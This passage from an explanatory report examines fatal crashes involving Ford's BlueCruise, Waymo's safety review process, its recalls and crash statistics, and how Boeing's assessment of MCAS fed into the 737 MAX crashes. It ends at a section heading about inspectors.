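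### San Antonio and Philadelphia

Ford's BlueCruise had both safeguards the NTSB wanted after Williston. Its hands-free mode works only on mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, and a camera tracks the driver's gaze. Even so, two Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary cars within eight days, killing three people. The NTSB investigated both crashes.

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol level was probably nearly four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds. The Ford driver was using the car's central screen to follow directions to a charging station.

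At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Mach-E in Philadelphia drove at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both of those drivers died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre; the legal limit is 0.08. She also had traces of cannabis in her blood and was probably using her phone. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

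Neither car braked. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving, a limit the owner's manual does not mention. Signs and bridges can look like stopped cars to the sensors, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden, unnecessary braking, the same concern that led Uber to suppress braking for one second. Emergency braking is a separate function that can in principle respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current technology to do so reliably at highway speed in the dark. An attentive driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car at night.

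Speed made the Philadelphia crash worse. At 45 mph, the Ford's driver would have had a clear view of the Hyundai for almost eight seconds instead of five, if no car ahead blocked it, and emergency braking would have been more likely to help. Ford offered a function that ties the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise. They could also set it to allow 20 mph over the limit, so even with the function on, the car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph. The NTSB named this weak connection between speed control and automation as a contributing factor. Ford also let drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had done so.

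A federal emergency braking standard, which most new cars must meet from September 2029, will cover part of this gap. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least begin braking at up to about 90 mph. The San Antonio car was going too fast for the first requirement to apply. The NTSB calculated that if the car had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph.

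### What the makers assumed about drivers

BlueCruise treats a driver as distracted after they look away from the road for five seconds. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 5 of every 5.2 seconds, or 96 percent of the time, without a warning.

The driver in San Antonio came fairly close to this pattern. In the five seconds before the impact, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout. He had received two alerts for longer lapses, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, and had gone back to the screen each time.

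In Philadelphia, the software recorded that the driver was looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A photograph from the cabin camera shows what looks like a phone in her hand, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The software classified him as looking at the road.

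Tesla had treated torque on the wheel as a sign of attention and relied on drivers to follow its advice about suitable roads. Ford used technical checks for both attention and road choice. But its design still assumed that drivers who glanced at the road noticed what was there, and it largely let them choose their speed. Under ISO 26262, an engaged driver lowers a hazard's rating. Both companies depended on drivers being engaged, but investigators found disengaged drivers in both companies' cars.

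Better instructions would probably not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver understood what BlueCruise could do, and his car had covered nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB did not find unfamiliarity with the system to be a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations. Experience may even increase the risk, because uneventful trips encourage automation complacency, as they seem to have done in Tempe. Design and marketing can affect how complacent drivers become. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makers' systems, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the maker.

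### Crashes the maker did not know about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff found a post by the driver on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, from NTSB investigators. No federal rule requires cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on, or to notify the maker of a crash. Ford recorded some data voluntarily, but its main BlueCruise module saved no data from the San Antonio crash and only the last two seconds before the Philadelphia crash. Without Ford's help, the police could not have determined that BlueCruise was on.

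These gaps distort the public record. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies can report only the crashes they know about. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford had filed 35. The difference may partly reflect how the systems perform and how much people use them, but Tesla's cars also notify the company of many crashes automatically. A maker can therefore look safer than its competitors because its cars report fewer of their crashes. The European Union already requires new cars to record the status of their accident-avoidance systems before a crash. NHTSA planned to propose additional recording requirements but abandoned the plan in 2025.

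The NTSB recommended in March 2026 that NHTSA require data recording, automatic crash notification and effective driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring, keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use and limit speeding more strictly.

In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes Ford's reply that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". According to ArcaMax, Ford also pointed out that emergency braking switches back on when the car restarts and that drivers are responsible for their speed.

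A driver-assistance system can have a safety defect even when it works as built. Tesla recalled two million cars because their design made misuse too easy. Ford is right that the investigators did not blame a broken part, but NHTSA still has to decide whether BlueCruise has this kind of defect. The agency had three investigations of the system pending in March, according to Shepardson. Its decision matters to existing owners because the NTSB's recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles.

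### What a driver-monitoring test would measure

Testing a driver-monitoring system is much simpler than testing a robotaxi's driving, which requires sampling an enormous range of situations. A person sits in the car and looks at a marked point for a set time, and an instrument records when the warning comes. The result is objective and repeatable, as American law requires of a safety standard, so NHTSA's reasons for not regulating driving competence are weak reasons for not regulating driver monitoring.

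Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, already runs such tests. To earn a top rating, according to the NTSB's summary, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds. It must also detect repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30, a count that resets only when the driver looks forward for two seconds. Finally, it must detect a driver using a phone, including one held against certain parts of the steering wheel.

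In the San Antonio crash, the driver got an alert 8 seconds before impact, after looking away for either 5 or 8 seconds. A three-second limit would have triggered the alert at least two seconds earlier, when the car was about 330 metres from the Honda instead of 270. But he looked back at the screen after that alert, and might have done the same after an earlier one.

The limit on repeated glances fits his behaviour better, because none of his forward glances in the last five seconds was long enough to reset the count. He is known to have looked away for at least 9 of the last 13 seconds, just short of the limit. Whether a warning would have sounded in time depends on glances that the car did not record. A driver could also evade the rule by looking away for almost 10 seconds in short bursts, looking ahead for two seconds and starting again, and so spend nearly 80 percent of the time looking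 elsewhere.

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but the European Union has legally required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. UN Regulation 171, an international rule for driver-assistance systems that took effect in 2024, requires systems to monitor the driver's engagement as a condition of type approval, whereas NHTSA questioned Autopilot's monitoring only after years of crashes.

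As the Philadelphia crash showed, a gaze test can establish where a driver's eyes point, but not whether she is sober or taking in what she sees. Ford's camera was not designed to detect impairment. Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology against drunk driving in all new cars. NHTSA missed that deadline, and its published plan for 2026 included no step beyond finishing its analysis of public comments.

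## Waymo's safety case and its recalls, 2020 to 2026

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the company, unlike Tesla and Ford, cannot count on a driver to correct the software. Waymo has the strongest internal procedure of the companies examined here for deciding when a system is ready, and its cars have a good crash record. But since late 2025 it has recalled them for passing stopped school buses, driving into standing water and entering closed freeway lanes. In November 2026 California barred them from its freeways.

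### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo holds a readiness review before it releases a safety-relevant software update, expands into a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers gather the evidence by running new software through recordings of earlier drives and testing it on public roads with a trained operator in the car. Whenever the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened without the takeover. They count it against the software if it prevented a crash, but not if the operator was merely being cautious, which avoids the main flaw in California's old disengagement counts.

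A separate programme simulates thousands of emergencies that other road users cause. It compares the software with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. This is a demanding standard, because many real crashes involve drunk or distracted drivers.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies in the review.

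| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazard analyses, and whether engineers have dealt with each cause above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the software and hardware pass the test for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in emergencies that others cause, against the model driver |
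| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other traffic |
| Rules of the road | Scores in scenario tests and predicted rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity risks | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
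| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service for new risks |

Each method has an owner, who reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, then decides. It also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them once the results are in. The board can attach limits to an approval, such as capping the fleet's mileage, allowing more driving in one city than another, or releasing the software to a few cars first.

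This procedure has the five things that Uber's "norms" lacked: measures, thresholds, responsible people, checks and consequences. But outsiders cannot tell whether the thresholds are strict, because Favarò and colleagues (2025) leave them out, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The board uses judgement to combine the results for the twelve criteria, so a release could apparently miss a target and still go ahead, although single events have blocked releases in the past, according to the paper.

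### The safety case and its auditors

The readiness review covers one release at a time, and Waymo's safety case is its argument that the review is sound. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain how the company constructs this case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The overall goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase ISO 26262 also uses. Waymo classifies hazards as architectural (such as a failed sensor), behavioural (such as misjudging a gap in traffic) or operational (such as a mistake by remote staff).

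For each criterion in the review, the safety case claims that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. For collision avoidance, Waymo must justify its choice of model driver and show that the simulations are accurate enough to support the comparison. To counter confirmation bias, the tendency to collect only favourable evidence, Waymo also records each argument's limitations and the alternatives it rejected.

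The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests. Other experts then check it, including the owners of the methods and a further independent reviewer, but they all work for Waymo. Much of the purpose of a safety case is to let sceptical readers find and challenge its weakest claim. They cannot do that here because Favarò and colleagues (2023) describe the method without presenting the safety case itself.

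Waymo has brought in the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD to audit parts of its programme. In December 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had confirmed that Waymo's arrangements for dealing with police, fire and ambulance crews met an industry guideline. The auditors took part in closed-course tests in which the cars had to recognise an officer's instructions and cope with an accident scene.

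Two more audits followed in November 2025, one of the safety case and one of remote assistance, according to Waymo (2025). TÜV SÜD checked the safety case process against an industry guide and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases, after reading the company's policies and interviewing staff. It also reviewed the training for remote assistance staff and spent several days watching them work. By Waymo's description, the auditors confirmed that the company follows a sound process, not that any particular release is safe. The audits took several months, so they probably overlapped with the period in 2025 when Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses.

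### How Waymo's crashes compare with those of human drivers

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 instead of 1,024. These figures include every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

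To match the two groups, Waymo took police crash records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, and kept only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It could not adjust for the time of day.

Waymo also raised the human rate, because about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment favours the company, but without it the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated was also 82 percent lower, with no such adjustment. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who developed the human benchmarks at Waymo, have published the method in peer-reviewed journals.

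A study by the IIHS, the insurers' research group, is stronger evidence because Waymo did not carry it out. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and events that were not real crashes. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

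Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The rate for human drivers in the same places and years was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. People often fail to report crashes they should, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

The results for individual cities are less reliable, because the two analyses disagree about San Francisco. The IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction of the three in San Francisco, at 90 percent. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police may explain the low figure in the IIHS study. The two analyses also cover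 different years and kinds of crash.

Both analyses rely on Waymo for the number of driverless miles, which other companies do not publish. The IIHS study could also be hard to repeat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) calls its method of reading every report by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. Neither result shows how safe Waymo's cars are at freeway speeds, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and the IIHS data end before the company offered freeway rides to the public. This limit became important in November 2026.

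### What mileage can prove

The calculation by Kalra and Paddock of RAND leads to a general rule. If cars have fatal crashes independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5 percent when λn = ln 20, or about 3. Driving n miles without a fatal crash therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile.

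Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* puts the US road death rate at 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. To show that its cars are no deadlier than that, a company would need to drive 3 / (1.02 × 10⁻⁸), or about 294 million miles, without a death. At the full-year 2025 rate of 1.10 (NHTSA, 2026), it would need about 273 million miles. To show that its cars' death rate is at most half the 2026 rate, it would need almost 590 million.

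Waymo's total is close to the lowest of these distances, but the calculation requires a record with no deaths. Waymo's figures imply three crashes in which someone died or was seriously injured, and they do not show how many were fatal. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city driving, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

The mileage provides much stronger evidence about serious crashes in general. With three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 7.75 divided by the mileage, or about 0.03 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 per million miles, about seven times as high. Police reports needed to classify some crashes may be missing, but a few more serious crashes would still leave the upper bound well below the human benchmark.

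These calculations assume that the car stays the same, but Waymo changes its software. The company traced its school bus fault to software released over 11 weeks, between 20 August and 5 November 2025. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so it drove roughly 22 million miles on those versions. Even if nobody died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3 per 22 million miles, more than 13 times the national rate.

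Waymo also draws on data from earlier releases, which is sensible because most of the software stays the same between versions. But miles driven on older software are good evidence only about behaviour that the update does not affect, and engineers may not know which behaviour that is. For example, a change meant to keep a car from blocking a bus may also affect how it responds to children getting off.

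Overall injury statistics can hide faults that occur only in rare situations. To use invented numbers, suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes 1 percent of them, and hits a child in one of every thousand illegal passes. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would meet about 27,000 stopped buses and pass 271 of them illegally. The expected number of injured children would be 0.27, so the injury statistics would probably show none. Even one injury would hardly change the 82 percent figure, but a count of illegal passes would make the fault obvious.

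### School buses and the pressure not to block traffic

In Waymo's early days in San Francisco, its cars repeatedly stopped where they blocked emergency vehicles and held up traffic, which angered emergency officials and local politicians, as Baron recalls in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The company later trained thousands of emergency workers, and its readiness review includes targets for stranded cars and delays.

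In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Given the fleet's mileage, the agency thought there had probably been earlier cases, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools counted six cases. Nobody was hurt in either city.

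Waymo said in its recall filing, quoted in *CarComplaints*' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, that the fault came from a feature designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had correctly stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Cruise may also have wanted to keep traffic moving when it made its cars pull over after a collision, and that feature too moved a car that should have stayed where it was.

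The filing may not fully explain the incidents. It attributes them to software released from 20 August, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates Atlanta's six cases from May onwards, so at least one may be older than the software. Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's chief executives, called the September incident an "edge case", which understates a problem that occurred about 20 times in one school district in under four months.

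Waymo finished updating its cars by 17 November and said that they now handled school buses better than human drivers do. Austin's schools asked the company not to operate when children travel, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., and NHTSA asked whether it had complied, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The Safety Board could impose such a restriction, since narrowing the operational design domain is one of its usual ways of limiting risk. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the district then recorded a 20th case, after the supposed fix.

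The formal recall, filed on 10 December 2025, therefore covered a repair that Waymo had already made and that had failed at least once. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March. Later updates may well have helped, but a car receives a citation only if someone sees the offence and reports it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

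In one case, the software in a Waymo car at a stopped school bus sent a remote assistant a yes-or-no question. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car went past the bus. Waymo's remote assistants answer questions about what the car has detected or suggest what it should do, while the software controls the steering and braking. Webb and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the software did not need this help for anything critical to safety, but deciding whether to pass a bus that children may be leaving is surely critical to safety.

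TÜV SÜD's audit covered the assistants' training and procedures, but Waymo's account of it includes no figure for how often trained assistants answer wrongly. That figure matters because even a low error rate can produce regular mistakes across a large fleet. If the cars sent 10,000 safety-relevant questions a week and assistants answered 99.9 percent correctly, ten answers a week would be wrong. The company therefore needs to know both how well it trains its staff and what its cars do after a wrong answer. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

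### Freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Before the launch, one of its engineering directors pointed out that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds. Construction and police activity, which Baron reports can differ between freeways and city streets, both soon caused problems.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles. In its filing, the company said that the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. There had been more than a dozen such incursions by then. The cars started to return to freeways in late July, after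 a software update.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Several officers had to block its path with their cars. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

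California's DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November. The order also covers driverless testing and has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in other states, but continued to test there with trained staff at the wheel.

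In April the state had gained the power to impose partial restrictions, and it used that power here. Waymo could keep serving city streets, where its record is good, whereas in 2023 the DMV had suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. The order effectively creates a competence test for one kind of road, but only after the cars had driven on it for a year.

### Whether a short list of tests would have found the faults

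The law could have required every release to pass five scenarios on a closed track: a stopped school bus, a lane closure marked with cones, a police car holding back traffic, a fire engine that needs to get past, and a wrong answer from a remote assistant. All five were foreseeable. Learner drivers study the first four, and Waymo was discussing construction and police activity before it opened its freeway service.

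The school bus test would have caught the fault only if it lasted long enough. Waymo's cars often stopped correctly and moved off later, so a tester who recorded a pass as soon as the car stopped would have missed the fault. The bus would need to keep its lights flashing for some minutes, with another bus waiting behind the car, to recreate the conditions in which the software calculated that the car was in the way. Waymo already tests its software against traffic rules, including ones that seldom apply, but the August 2025 release still reached the public with the fault. Perhaps its school bus scenarios ended too early or did not include a reason for the car to move.

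The number of runs also matters. If a fault appears in a fraction p of encounters, the probability of seeing it at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 95 percent chance of finding a fault takes 59 runs if it appears once in 20 encounters and 299 if it appears once in 100, as the 3/n rule would suggest. The school districts counted violations but not every encounter between a Waymo car and a bus, so the fault's frequency cannot be calculated from their figures. A track test is practical for the more frequent fault, but most of the runs for the rarer one would have to be simulated.

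Construction-zone failures look easier to test for in one respect, because the fault probably recurred readily in certain layouts. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. But a test would have to include such a layout to reveal the fault. The November failures also came after an update meant to solve the problem, and a car that handles one arrangement of cones may fail at another, so the tests would need to vary the spacing, the lighting and the nearby hazards. As with NHTSA's planned driving tests, officials would also have to stop developers from tuning their software to a known layout, for instance by keeping the exact layout secret.

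Testers need only a closed road and two cars to stage a police traffic break. TÜV SÜD tested how Waymo's cars respond to officers in 2024, before the freeway service opened, so even a good result would have been weak evidence of how they handle a traffic break. The remote assistance test is simpler. A tester deliberately gives the car a wrong answer and checks whether it drives past a bus whose flashing lights are in full view of its cameras. If it does, one mistaken click by a staff member is enough to cause a violation.

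A list of five scenarios would have missed some failures. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. Its cars also shut down in San Francisco during a power cut. Officials could add a scenario after each failure of this kind, but the list would still miss the first one.

The direct cost would be modest for a company of Waymo's size. Running five scenarios 60 times each, at ten minutes a run, would take 50 hours on the track, or about a week. Assuming the track, staff and equipment cost $20,000 a day, seven days would cost $140,000, and testing one release a month would cost about $1.7 million a year. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so this would add less than 7 cents a trip. A competitor with 10,000 trips a week would pay over $3 a trip for the same tests, which is a reason to let small fleets run fewer of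 them or share facilities.

Delay could be a bigger drawback than the expense of testing. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a rule prevented 2 million miles of the cars' city driving and people travelled in average human-driven cars instead, there would be about six more injury crashes. But the fleet can usually keep running the previous version while a new one is tested on the track. The exception is an update that repairs a dangerous fault, which the law could let a company release immediately and test afterwards.

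On new kinds of road, by contrast, testing delays the service itself. A few weeks of freeway tests in 2025 would have delayed freeway service, whose safety benefit nobody had measured. Waymo then lost about ten weeks of freeway driving between May and July 2026, and lost more from November.

Most of the benefit depends on repeating the tests for each release. A single test before Waymo opened in Austin would not have found a fault introduced in a later update. California's new rules do not require a new application for routine updates, so a release with a fault like the one in August 2025 could still reach the state's streets without any outside test.

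## The Boeing 737 MAX: mandatory certification that relied on the manufacturer

Uber could test its cars in Arizona without any official's approval, but a manufacturer may not sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, certifies that the design meets its safety standards. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. By 10 March 2019, two of these aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

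How well a mandatory test works depends on who sets its assumptions and who sees the data. In both 737 MAX crashes, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had assessed MCAS using assumptions about pilots that FAA guidance allowed, and it did not tell the agency about a simulator test that cast doubt on those assumptions.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

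The MAX is an update of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. It has larger engines than the previous model, and these tend to raise the nose further when the aircraft is already flying at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air). If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle acceptably at high angles of attack.

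According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS was active when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would lower the nose of an aircraft in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again if the reading was still too high five seconds after they let go. A broken sensor could give a false reading for the rest of the flight, so the cycle could keep repeating. The surest way to stop it was to cut power to the stabilizer's motor with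 two other switches.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose until a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the captain reported several alerts but did not mention using the switches.

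A different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. If a false sensor reading kept pushing the nose down, pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer and leave the power to the stabilizer off. Boeing and the FAA had decided the software needed changing but did not consider the risk high enough to justify further action in the meantime, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020).

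On 10 March 2019, the reading from an angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS movement. After the second, the crew apparently cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the FAA had instructed, but the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have restored the power to correct the stabilizer electrically. MCAS acted again five seconds after their last correction. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

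Pilot inexperience is a weak explanation for the two crashes, because three of the four pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. Critics of both airlines blamed it, along with poor maintenance. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight showed that recovery was possible, but they had a third pilot to help.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. For normal flight, it rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four classes, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Like the controllability score for cars, this rating depended on people coping with the fault. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, correct it immediately and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

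The FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the certification. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the assumed pilot response time to FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, which would be little more than 1 degree in four seconds, and a pilot should be able to overcome that. But the first activations in the two crashes lasted 9 and 10 seconds, long enough to move the stabilizer about 2.4 and 2.7 degrees at the same rate.

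The team found no study that supported the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time comes from 1960s guidance on autopilots, which crews then watched constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer response times, even for events they expected. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a broken sensor, so the pilots had only one problem to deal with. In the real flights, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

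Once pilots cut electric power to the stabilizer, they must move it by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes harder as the aircraft speeds up. Boeing's engineering simulator also did not reproduce this resistance, so Boeing could not use it to test whether a crew would be strong enough to recover that way.

Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each of them. Otherwise, the error accumulates. If each activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse only half of that, the error is 1.25 degrees after one activation and 5 degrees after four.

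In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a fault could produce, to require the same reassessment for other airliners, and to inform foreign regulators. It also asked for validated methods of testing how pilots respond and new rules requiring their use. Finally, it asked for design standards for systems that show a crew which problem to tackle first, and a requirement to install those systems. Boeing would have tested MCAS much better by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and giving them an unannounced sensor failure with all the resulting alerts.

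### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing originally intended MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a version with more authority to move the stabilizer at low speed. The chair of the joint review wrote that MCAS had changed from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

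Accounts differ on how much of its safety work Boeing repeated. According to the NTSB's report, pilots evaluated the new version of MCAS in a simulator and the hazard class stayed the same. The House committee found that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system or analyse its possible failures. The findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review help reconcile these accounts. Boeing's written safety assessment covered revision C of the MCAS requirements, which contained only high-speed values, and the review found no documented safety analysis of the software after that revision. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing apparently had pilots fly the new version but did not redo the engineering analysis, because it considered high speed the critical case.

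A separate analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. Boeing examined only the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. It had rated this combination catastrophic before adding MCAS, so it saw no reason to update the analysis. It therefore did not examine how MCAS would respond to one false reading, which is much more likely than two simultaneous failures.

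Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. In 2015 an employee had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and after a test flight in June 2016 an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

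### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

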